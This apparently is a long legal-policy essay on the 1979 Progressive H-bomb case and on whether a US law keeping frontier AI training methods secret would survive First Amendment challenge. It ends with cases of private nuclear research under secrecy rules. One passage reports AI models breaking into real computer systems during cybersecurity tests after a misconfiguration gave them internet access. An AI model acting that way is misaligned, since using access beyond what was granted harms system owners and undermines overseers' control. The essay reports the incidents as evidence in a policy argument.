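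The case under section 224(b) depended on whether the editors had "reason to believe" that anyone would use the article to injure the United States or help another country. Erwin Knoll, the editor, and Samuel Day, the managing editor, both swore that they did not. The government replied that they did, because the Energy Department had warned them before publication. Warren found for the government. His brief explanation was mainly that not all the data was available to the public in the same form.

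Warren evidently considered what the evidence gave the editors reason to think, not what they sincerely believed. This makes section 224(b) much easier to use against outsiders, because if an official warning is enough, the government can create the required state of mind by sending a letter. Warren also wrote that publication *would* injure the United States or give another country an advantage, but he did not separately examine whether anyone would use the data in that way. He held that the statute was not vague as applied to the article. This holding is little guide to borderline cases, because the design of a hydrogen bomb is so clearly Restricted Data.

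Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, and by his own account the injunction would be the first of its kind in American history. Wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about nuclear annihilation. A later court could correct the first mistake but not the second. Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated the article like a report of troop movements in wartime and placed it within the exception in *Near*, even though the country was at peace.

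Warren did not use a formula, but his argument resembles a calculation of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that publication leads to a catastrophe, *D* the cost of the catastrophe, and *S* the cost of wrongly silencing the magazine. A judge who wanted to minimise the expected cost would issue the injunction if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

If *p* is one in a million, *D* must be about a million times as large as *S*. The end of civilisation might well meet that condition, so on this reasoning a judge could restrain almost any publication with a remote connection to nuclear war. Stewart's test prevents this because the word "surely" requires a high *p*, however large *D* is. Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, but he mostly discussed what the article *could* do, and he referred in his conclusions to a "likelihood" of injury.

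The judge's approach was defensible, because a court that waits until a nuclear disaster is certain will act too late, and publication, unlike an injunction, can't be reversed. But delay also did some harm. *Scientific American*, in a brief supporting *The Progressive*, argued that withholding information while the public needs it can have the same effect as denying it altogether.

Warren was uneasy enough to propose an alternative to an injunction. On 26 March he suggested a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, which would have ten days to try to settle what the magazine should delete. The press report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* states that the magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused because they did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable. Warren issued the injunction the same day.

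### How the case ended

In May, on an open shelf of the Los Alamos library, an ACLU researcher found a 1956 Livermore laboratory report on American hydrogen bomb tests. Officials had declassified it by mistake. According to Morland, it contained test results and cryptic references to design, but no drawings or explanations. The government argued that a reader would need Morland's article to make sense of it. On 15 June, according to Justia's *1979 Western District of Wisconsin US Federal District Court Case Law*, Warren refused to lift the injunction. The appeal court and the Supreme Court both declined to hear the matter quickly.

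Three appeal judges heard the case in Chicago in mid-September. By then, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government had moved away from Stewart's standard and was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The Chicago Tribune objected that many disputes that affect people's lives are highly technical.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, made the appeal irrelevant. He collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The winner would be the first person whose design the Energy Department classified. In August, without having seen Morland's description, he wrote Senator Charles Percy an 18-page letter describing his own design and asking why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. Copies went to several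 newspapers.

The Energy Department classified the letter, and on Saturday, 15 September, the government obtained an order from a San Francisco judge barring the *Daily Californian*, a Berkeley student newspaper, from printing it. The *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, published it the next day. On Monday the government dropped both cases. The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) quotes a Justice Department spokesman, Terrence Adamson, who said the letter had exposed the three concepts the government was trying to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of one word, "Dismissed". *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue.

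People disagreed about how much Hansen's letter revealed. The reporter Robert Gillette wrote that it appeared to go far beyond any earlier public account of how the weapon works. Morland says it contained obvious errors and only a vague explanation of the main idea, and he regards it as the government's excuse for abandoning a failing case. Administration officials called it more accurate than Morland's article. But the letter was in print, and the Chicago Tribune published the full text that Tuesday, so an injunction against one magazine could no longer keep the concepts secret.

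Adamson said the government might still bring criminal charges. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of helping the writers. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

### How the lawsuit confirmed the secret

Before the suit, Morland's diagram was an amateur's guess. Warren found that public sources suggested several possible designs, and foreign scientists had no way of knowing which was right. To obtain an injunction, the government had to show that the article contained Restricted Data and would help another country. A mistaken design would not help, so the government had to swear that Morland's was largely correct. It acknowledged in a secret memorandum that the litigation by its nature confirmed the accuracy of the material.

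Suppose a foreign laboratory has eight plausible designs and needs a year to investigate each. If it takes them in random order, it will reach the right one after four and a half years on average. If another government confirms which design is correct, the laboratory needs only one year. Without that confirmation, a magazine article would have saved the laboratory little of that time.

The affidavits also revealed details, because the government removed some page references from a public version of Postol's second affidavit but left the same references in his first. Anyone who compared the two could see which pages mattered. In a secret brief, the magazine's lawyer listed the three concepts he thought the government wanted to suppress. The department's head of classification corrected the list, and Morland read censored versions of these papers after the case ended. He used what he had learned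 during the litigation, together with other sources, to correct errors in the article the government had sued to suppress, and the magazine printed a full page of corrections a month later.

While the injunction was in force, Postol, Marsh and colleagues, the physicists who later wrote *Born Secret*, complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government had released classified information through its own lawsuit. They asked for a congressional investigation. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Energy Department, which classified it. The *Daily Californian* published it in June anyway, and student newspapers in Illinois, Wisconsin and Michigan followed.

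The government could have avoided confirming the design by saying nothing, but then the magazine would have published the article. Secret hearings only reduce this problem, because readers can infer from the existence of a lawsuit that the article contains something important. A request to delete specific passages, like the one the department made before it sued, reveals even more to its recipient. Such requests work best with authors who agree to keep quiet, and *The Progressive* wanted to provoke a fight.

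### The authority of the ruling and later views of it

In this case, a trial judge enforced the born secret rule in peacetime against a private publisher with no government ties, and kept the injunction in force after part of the secret had been found in a library. The case did not establish that the rule is constitutional, because Warren's ruling was only preliminary, no higher court reviewed it, and a trial court's opinion does not bind other judges. He also did not decide whether the government could have punished the editors after publication, a point the defence had not contested.

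Commentators have still disagreed about who won. The Christian Science Monitor, reviewing Morland's book in 1981, wrote that he and the magazine had won. They gained the freedom to publish, but not a judgment. The encyclopedia article *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009) describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for classification decisions. It is a precedent only in the sense that another judge may find it persuasive. The New York Times columnist Anthony Lewis thought even that was dangerous, pointing out in September 1979 that a restraint had operated for six months and that later administrations and courts could cite it.

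His newspaper had changed its position during the case. On 11 March it called a week or two of restraint tolerable, but two weeks later it wrote that the government had failed to prove certain and immediate harm. Other editors shifted the same way. In May the board of the American Society of Newspaper Editors voted unanimously to support the appeal, after a committee had hesitated to recommend doing so.

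The government's supporters did not concede that the article was harmless. On the day the government withdrew, Adamson said that publishing the letter had injured the United States by making it easier for other countries to obtain the weapon. *The H-Bomb Secret Article*, a hostile column from 1979, asked why a magazine that favoured disarmament would print information that the government expected to spread nuclear weapons. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, objected on more tactical grounds, telling the court that the magazine could make its political argument without most of the disputed passages and that it had a duty to other publications not to provoke a First Amendment case they might all lose.

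Later events provide little support for Warren's gravest fear, but they can't settle whether publication did harm. India said in 1998 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and North Korea said the same in 2017. Outside experts have doubted India's claim in particular. Both countries had large weapons programmes, and the case record does not show whether the article or Hansen's letter saved them any time.

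DeVolpi and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would stop treating as secret anything a competent person could deduce from public information. It would still protect results that nobody can get without an expensive and visible programme, such as measurements from nuclear tests. Under this rule, Morland's concepts would not have been secret, but the data in the misfiled Livermore report would have been. The government would also avoid confirming a good guess in court. The rule's weakness is that somebody must decide what a competent person could deduce, and Bethe and Kidder could not agree on that even with full access to the secret.

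## Whether courts would uphold an AI secrecy law

A laboratory or researcher who challenged an AI secrecy law would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. The judge would ask whether the law restricts speech, how strong a justification the restriction needs, and whether the government has the evidence to provide that justification. No American court appears to have decided these questions for AI techniques. Mark and Scher work through many of them in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), but the institute that supervised their study calls it, in a note to the paper, a starting point on a subject outside the institute's expertise.

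### Papers, source code and model weights

A paper that explains a training method in English and equations is plainly speech. Even *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) excludes academic research and readable source code from its argument. In July 2026 a federal court also protected people who study technology by temporarily blocking an immigration policy aimed at noncitizen researchers and fact-checkers. The court found that the policy probably targeted protected research because of its viewpoint, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), which helped bring the case. That ruling would only partly help someone challenging a secrecy law, because the law would single out a subject rather than a viewpoint.

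Source code, the human-readable text of a program, is harder to classify because it both explains a method and carries it out. The best-known case began when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as a doctoral student at Berkeley, or a paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that encryption source code is expression when cryptographers use it to communicate. They had evidence that cryptographers write code to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them.

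The *Bernstein* decision, which people often cite as proof that code is speech, does not bind judges even in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, then never ruled. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his paper and code.

Two other appeals courts soon reached related conclusions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit ruled for a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. But it also held that restrictions on the code need only pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court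 did not decide whether the export rules passed that test.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a government can win under that test. The defendant had posted the source code and object code (the version a machine runs) of a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that both could be speech when one programmer communicates with another. It still upheld the ban because Congress had restricted the program for its ability to unlock discs, not for any idea it expressed.

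The most recent appeals ruling gives programmers less protection. New Jersey made it a crime to send unlicensed residents digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, a court must look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and why. The company that published the files lost because its complaint did not explain what they were or what they expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since it confirmed that some code is covered.

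The law could soon change again. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs of expressiveness. The Court then told New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. The request shows some interest but does not mean the Court will take the case.

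If a frontier laboratory posted the code for a new training algorithm beside a paper so that other engineers could study it, the laboratory would probably have a First Amendment claim under any of these decisions. The claim would be weaker if the laboratory sent the same code to a customer's computers to run, with nobody expected to read it. Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, discuss and refine them, but they add that a court might treat a company's commercial algorithm differently from Bernstein's academic one.

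Model weights have the weakest claim to First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein was answering a comment led by CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, which told the Commerce Department that rules on open models must satisfy the First Amendment. He argues that weights mainly instruct a machine, and that even a skilled engineer cannot read ideas in billions of numbers. He allows for exceptions, since users may have a right to run a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game, and someone might distribute weights as a protest against AI regulation.

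Mark and Scher agree with him about weights, which they compare to object code. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but Krause points out that the judges expressed no opinion on it because they had no evidence of its expressive uses. *Corley* is also more favourable to object code than Mark and Scher's comparison implies. A researcher who shared weights so that colleagues could study how a model works might therefore persuade a judge that the sharing was expressive. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues more broadly that export controls on language models threaten free expression because people need the tools to communicate.

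Under these distinctions, the government has the least freedom to restrict written explanations, which are what a secrecy law is meant to control. It has the most freedom to restrict weights, but a born secret rule does little to protect them.

An AI agent's unread research log raises a different question, because no person has said anything yet. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker with rights of its own, but they expect courts to protect text that a person produces by using a model, partly because readers have a right to receive it. On that view, Congress could regulate how a laboratory stores its agents' logs more easily than it could stop the laboratory's staff from publishing what they find in them.

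### Whether the law would be a prior restraint

A rule that researchers must obtain declassification before they publish is a prior restraint, just as an injunction is, because it in effect requires a licence to speak. Mark and Scher argue that classifying research restrains nobody until the government enforces the classification, as it tried to do with the Pentagon Papers. Their argument fits a newspaper that chooses to print a leaked document, but it is less convincing for a born secret law with criminal penalties, since a researcher who risks prison by publishing without permission will usually wait for permission.

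Courts accept some licensing systems for speech if the law includes safeguards. Mark and Scher list four, drawn largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide quickly, the speaker must be able to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Congress could provide the last three in an AI law by giving the agency 30 days to ask a judge for an order blocking publication, and allowing publication if the agency missed the deadline. Clear standards would be harder to write because it is difficult to define a dangerous technique.

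Safeguards of this kind would make a delay for review easier to defend, but the government would still have to justify a permanent ban on a particular paper. Mark and Scher think courts would apply the Pentagon Papers standard to such a ban and ask whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

It is easy to show that the damage would be irreparable, because nobody can take back a published method, but much harder to show that it would be direct and immediate. Before a published training method leads to a disaster, a hostile group must learn it from the publication rather than find it independently, have enough chips and data, get the method to work at scale, produce a model with a dangerous ability that existing models lack, and use it successfully before anyone stops them. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance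 of all five would be about 33% (0.8⁵). At 50% each, it would be about 3%. A legislator might find either risk intolerable if the disaster were large enough, but both are far too low to say that publication would "surely" cause it.

Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the government had direct evidence of what the bomb does. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. They therefore expect courts to uphold a restraint on AI research only where hard evidence supports it.

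### Whether the events of 2026 change the evidence

The government could now offer a court much better evidence that AI is dangerous. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools. Given this evidence, a judge would have trouble calling the risk of AI-assisted hacking speculative.

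But these are examples of harm from using a model. In Anthropic's tests, the danger came from already trained models with internet access. The British agency described attackers who used cheap open models or bought illicit access to others, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This evidence supports controls on access, testing and release, but to restrain a paper on training methods, the government would have to show that the paper itself would give attackers something they lacked.

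A government lawyer could reply that the open models exist partly because developers published their methods. This is a fair point about causes and would carry weight with Congress, but in court the government would need specific evidence. The best evidence would be an experiment in which officials trained two models with the same data and computing power, one with the secret method and one without, and found that only the first could carry out a serious attack. Even then, the defence could ask how soon a foreign laboratory would have found the method anyway.

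In 2026, two American laboratories found weaknesses in cryptography with the help of AI systems. These findings come closer to information that is dangerous to publish, because an attacker who read about such a weakness might exploit it. But a law on AI training techniques would not cover them, because they are about ciphers.

The government's response in 2026 also focused on models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export, and notes that the department's letter restricted access by citizenship as well as by territory. If officials had instead classified the method behind Mythos, they would have faced the stronger constitutional objection, and the model would have remained in use.

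### Strict scrutiny and national security

A law can also restrict speech by punishing it afterwards. If the law applies because of what the speech is about, it is content-based and must normally pass strict scrutiny. A ban on publishing frontier training methods would be content-based, since an engineer could publish a paper on solar cells but not one on a new way to train a model.

The government would seek intermediate scrutiny by arguing, as in *Corley*, that it was restricting a technique's function, not its expression. That argument could work for code that runs without anyone reading it. It should fail for a paper, because the harm the government fears comes from the communication itself, since a paper can help a rival only if someone reads and understands it.

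National security is a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court has sometimes let the government restrict speech to protect it. The most useful precedent for an AI law is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach two US-designated terrorist organisations, one Kurdish and one Sri Lankan, to use international law and settle their conflicts peacefully. A federal statute made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training. The Court ruled against the activists six to three, even though the statute restricted speech because of its content.

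*Holder* would help the government in two ways. The Court did not ask for proof that either group was about to attack the United States, so a risk need not be imminent to count. It also deferred to the view of Congress and the executive that peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence or help it play for time. Mark and Scher compare such training to an open model that makes a weapon easier to build. They expect the analogy to work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

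However, the statute in *Holder* covered only speech directed to designated groups or coordinated with them. Anyone could still praise the groups or publish articles that happened to help them. The Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could ban such independent speech, even if the government showed that it benefited terrorists. *Holder* therefore supports punishing an engineer who privately coaches a hostile military's laboratory, but offers little support for punishing one who publishes the same advice.

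The second precedent is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided on 17 January 2025. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to American users. All nine justices upheld the law. The Court accepted the government's concern that China could obtain data on about 170 million Americans. It gave substantial weight to predictions by Congress and the executive about how China might use the data, and did not require evidence that China had already done so.

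An AI secrecy law would also depend on predictions about China, so the government would certainly cite this ruling. But the Court only assumed that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because the law was about foreign control and data collection, regardless of the videos' content. It stressed that its decision was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. *TikTok* would support limits on foreign ownership of a frontier laboratory, but it gives much less support to a rule that stops an American scientist from describing an experiment to other Americans.

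In a third ruling, *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a restriction on an American company and still upheld it after reviewing the evidence. Twitter wanted to publish how many national security demands for user data it had received, and the FBI treated the figures as classified. The ruling helps the government because it binds trial judges in California. But Twitter knew the figures only because the government had sent it the demands, while a laboratory that discovers a training method has not learned it from the government.

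Even if the government has a compelling interest, the law must be narrowly tailored. Mark and Scher quote the Supreme Court's remark that this doesn't mean "perfectly tailored", but a judge would look for speech the law restricts unnecessarily and for equal dangers it leaves unaddressed. A list of topics that covers coursework and safety research would fail because it restricts speech unnecessarily. A definition limited to specific dangerous capabilities would have a better chance.

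On the second count, the government has been tolerating very similar risks. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the voluntary federal review of new AI models apparently excludes those with published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Commerce Department also exempted published weights from an export rule because it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The department began to withdraw the rule in May 2025. A challenger could fairly ask why a scientist must keep a method secret when anyone can download a capable model.

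Governments are also starting to require AI companies to disclose more. A California law makes developers post a summary of the data they used to train their models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the statute, which requires only a high-level summary. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would also require information on how developers train models. A secrecy law would have to specify how much detail is safe to publish. If one federal rule required a laboratory to publish a description and another made publishing it a crime,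 a court would have good reason to doubt that either was carefully drafted.

The government would also have to explain why less restrictive measures were not enough. It could instead require laboratories to secure their model weights or test models before release, or it could control exports of advanced chips. None of these measures would stop a method from spreading, but Congress should put evidence of that on record when it passes the law. A court is more likely to defer to a finding Congress made after an investigation than to an argument government lawyers thought of later.

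### Vagueness, state of mind and public information

A criminal law is void if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no real standard for enforcing it. The New Jersey case suggests that a carefully drafted law could survive this challenge. Defense Distributed complained that nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, because a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. Krause rejected this because the statute covered a narrow class of digital files, and what those files could do was a question of fact. When a rule is clear but a case is hard, the jury decides, and it must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt.

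If an AI law forbade publishing anything that would "significantly advance" frontier AI, people could disagree about what the words meant even if they knew every fact about the method. A rule that covered "a training method that reduces the computing power needed to reach score X on test Y by a factor of ten" would give a jury a factual question to decide. But a student with a few rented chips would still be unable to find out whether a method qualified. The required state of mind therefore matters, because a law that applied only to people who knew that a method met the threshold would not punish the student.

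In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the defendants argued that the Espionage Act's phrase "relating to the national defense" was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld it because the government also had to prove intent or reason to believe that the information would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which the Court took to require bad faith. Section 224 of the Atomic Energy Act states this requirement in very similar words, so copying them would strengthen an AI law against a vagueness challenge.

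That protection would be weak if judges treated an official warning as proof of the defendant's state of mind, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot convict someone of making threats without showing that the person was at least reckless about how others would understand them. The ruling concerned threats, not secrets, but it suggests that today's Court would be uneasy about imprisoning a researcher for failing to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The safest wording would require proof that the defendant knew the method was covered and either knew that a hostile group would use it or consciously ignored a serious risk that one would. Under that wording, prosecutors would win few cases against people who published to get credit for their work.

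Congress could also let researchers ask in advance whether they may publish borderline work. Zhang and Henderson recommend something similar for models that may contain nuclear secrets. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a regular process for smaller developers, who cannot rely on private conversations with officials as the large laboratories do. A researcher who receives no answer by a set deadline should be free to publish.

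An AI secrecy law would need an express exception for information that is already public. The export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and the essay in the Harvard Law Review describes that exception as reflecting the First Amendment value of free access to information. Without a similar clause, an American professor could commit a crime by teaching from a Chinese paper that students could read online. In *Gorin*, the Court thought a person who passed on reports the government had published was unlikely to have the required bad faith.

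Whether the exception should cover methods made public by a leak is a harder question. If it does, one thief can end the secrecy for everybody. If it doesn't, newspapers and researchers cannot discuss what their readers already have. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded telephone call about a labour dispute but had not made the recording themselves. Krause reads the case narrowly, emphasising that the call was about a public issue. On that reading, a journalist who used a leaked document to report that a laboratory was taking dangerous risks would be better protected than one who printed the full training recipe. Congress could write a similar distinction into the law by exempting reports that leave out the technical details needed to use a method.

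### Three possible drafts

Congress could choose among at least three kinds of law, which differ mainly in whom they bind. The first would forbid anyone to disclose a covered technique. It would be the closest to a strict born secret rule and would apply to a student who rediscovers a laboratory's algorithm. It would also restrict independent speech, which the statute upheld in *Holder* did not. The government would have to defend its definition of a covered technique as applied to every university and hobbyist in the country. A court would probably strike down such a ban on research papers, or confine it to a small class of methods for causing mass casualties.

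The second would require a licence to train models above a certain size, and would bind licence holders and their staff to secrecy. The government could argue that it was regulating a dangerous activity and binding only people who had chosen to take part. The group would be small, its members would know the rules, and the agency could tell them which findings were covered. That would answer most objections about vagueness. *Twitter* shows that the government can sometimes stop a particular company from publishing particular secret facts.

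A licence does not remove the First Amendment problem. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give speech less protection just because the speaker is a licensed professional. *Software is Speech* (2026), an advocacy paper from Coin Center, which defends cryptocurrency developers, argues that the government can never require a licence from people who only publish and maintain software. Congress could meet part of that objection by requiring a licence only from those who conduct large training runs and leaving everyone else free to write about AI. The secrecy duty would still stop licensed laboratories from publishing their own discoveries, so the government would need strong evidence for restricting each class of findings and would have to provide a quick route to court. The owners of those discoveries might also claim compensation.

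Under the third draft, the government would ask for secrecy in return for something it provides, such as a research contract or time on a federal supercomputer. Precedents support this approach much more strongly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that his book contained nothing classified. Ordinary classification already works in a similar way for defence contractors. A laboratory that agreed to keep certain results secret could not easily object if the government enforced the agreement.

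A secrecy condition on government funding must stay within the project the government is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS, because the rule controlled what they said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, the government could keep secret a method developed on its supercomputer, but it would have trouble using a small contract to control everything a laboratory discovered with its own money.

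The government also cannot punish a company for criticising it. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. An early decision, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, found that the department had ignored procedures set by Congress, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures. It also mentioned warnings from outside groups that the government's actions were discouraging open discussion of AI safety. Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won* reports that in August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's First Amendment rights. The case was about retaliation, so it doesn't prevent the government from putting secrecy terms in a contract, but it suggests that officials would risk losing in court if they blacklisted a laboratory for publicly opposing those terms.

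| | Ban on all speakers | Duty on licensed laboratories | Condition of contracts or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Everyone in the United States | Laboratories that train the largest models, and their staff | Laboratories that accept the terms, and their staff |
| Main legal weakness | Restricts independent speech by people with no link to the government | Still restricts what a company says about its own discoveries | Cannot reach far beyond the work the government supports |
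| Likely result in court | Fails for most research papers | Uncertain, with better prospects for short delays and narrow categories | Stands if the terms are clear and stay within the project |
| What it gives up | Little coverage, but a high chance of losing the whole rule | Students, universities and smaller companies | Any laboratory that pays its own way and declines the offer |

The third draft is the most likely to survive a court challenge, but it would protect the least, because a frontier laboratory with enough private money and chips could refuse its terms and publish whatever it liked. The second draft would cover most places where expensive discoveries happen, so a legislator who wanted more than voluntary secrecy would probably have to accept its greater legal risk.

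Congress could combine the two and also make it a crime for anyone to knowingly give a secret technique to a foreign military or terrorist group, or work with one to use it. *Holder* would support that addition far better than a general ban. The law would still not cover the student who publicly posted an algorithm. Congress should write each part to survive if a court strikes down another.

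## What the law would do to private laboratories

Any secrecy law that went further than voluntary contracts would mainly affect frontier laboratories. The best guide to its effects is the experience of the few companies that did sensitive nuclear research with their own money. None of them fought the government in court, so their cases show how officials applied the born secret rule but not whether it was lawful.

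### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, which helps to separate the uranium-235 needed for reactors and bombs. In 1960 several American companies wanted to start centrifuge research. According to a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, which the U.S. Congress published in 1980, the Atomic Energy Commission feared that cheap, small centrifuge plants would be easy to hide. But shutting American firms out would have left the market to foreign companies. European companies had done much of the recent work, and according to the National Security Archive the German and Dutch programmes were commercial and unclassified.

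The Commission therefore let companies do the research under its security rules. From April 1961 the rules applied even to companies that did not want to see government secrets, because the Commission assumed, without saying so, that their own work would produce Restricted Data. By 1964 the Commission's contractors were far ahead of private industry, and its staff saw little reason to keep sharing centrifuge data. Quist writes that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their research, and that all four complied.

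In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission reversed itself and announced that industry could see its enrichment technology, and seven companies eventually took part. In *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973), Abajian and Fishman, executives at one of the seven, complained that detailed cost figures were still secret and that this was one reason industry had been slow to plan new plants. They had an obvious interest in getting more data, and they also blamed the enormous cost of plants and the risk of competition from the government. Meanwhile, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to pool their centrifuge research and were building three pilot plants. The Commission had still held back American firms for several years without holding back the Europeans.

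Secrecy did not keep the centrifuge from spreading either. Burr notes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that the United States and its European allies had an understanding on centrifuge secrecy from 1960. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still stole the technology, which later reached Iran and North Korea.

The Commission also spent more than five years trying to write a general rule for what it called Private Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected in 1965 that Congress would surely have mentioned a step as drastic as controlling private research. He read section 141 as a statement of policy that granted no power, and noted that the clearance provisions referred to contractors and licensees. The Commission's own lawyer admitted that these arguments had substantial merit. The Commission shelved the rule in January 1969, after two rounds of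 public criticism in 1967 and 1968. It relied instead on no-cost contracts, under which companies accepted secrecy duties without payment.

An AI law can avoid this problem by expressly covering privately funded research and specifying the duties that follow. The Commission had only a definition to rely on, and the government's own lawyers doubted that it was enough.

### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, became interested in laser fusion after the Commission sent him to a conference in the Soviet Union in 1968. His calculations suggested that a laser could crush a tiny sphere of hydrogen fuel until it fused, which might lead to a cheap reactor. Keeve Siegel, who ran KMS Industries in Michigan, agreed to pay for the research. According to Scienceline (2015), Brueckner told the government about the research in October 1969. Because compressing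 the fuel resembled a step in the hydrogen bomb, officials told him his work was classified and he had to stop.

In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner recalled that he and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, who let them resume after only a few months. He thought the Commission had been strict but reasonable, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression. A new company, KMS Fusion, hired about 40 scientists. Brueckner's papers suggest that all had to be American citizens with no past work on military lasers.

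The Commission was also a competitor, since its laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos worked on laser fusion too. In September 1972 Livermore scientists published a paper on laser compression in *Nature*. It included material that Brueckner could not have published earlier because it was classified, and he had no warning of the paper. He was upset, but accepted that the government laboratories were better placed to get their work declassified. An AI agency that ran its own research programme, or relied on one favoured laboratory for advice, would create the same grievance.

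The case also shows how hard it can be to say where a private idea came from. A Los Alamos scientist accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied that, but he had consulted at Los Alamos in 1953, knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and conceded that this knowledge had probably influenced his designs. Many AI researchers have worked at two or three laboratories and would have the same difficulty tracing their ideas.

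KMS Fusion announced in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons, but its early estimate of the laser energy it needed was too low by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left that year. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) records that by 1976 the company was working for the government under contract. Its business plan failed more because of the physics than because of secrecy. Inverse credits Brueckner's patent filings with prompting the declassification of Livermore's earliest work on laser fusion.

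### SILEX

The Australian company Silex Systems began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers in 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process in 1996. On 26 June 2001 the Energy Department announced that certain elements of the process were Restricted Data. The department did not identify those elements in its notice, so it avoided confirming a secret in public.

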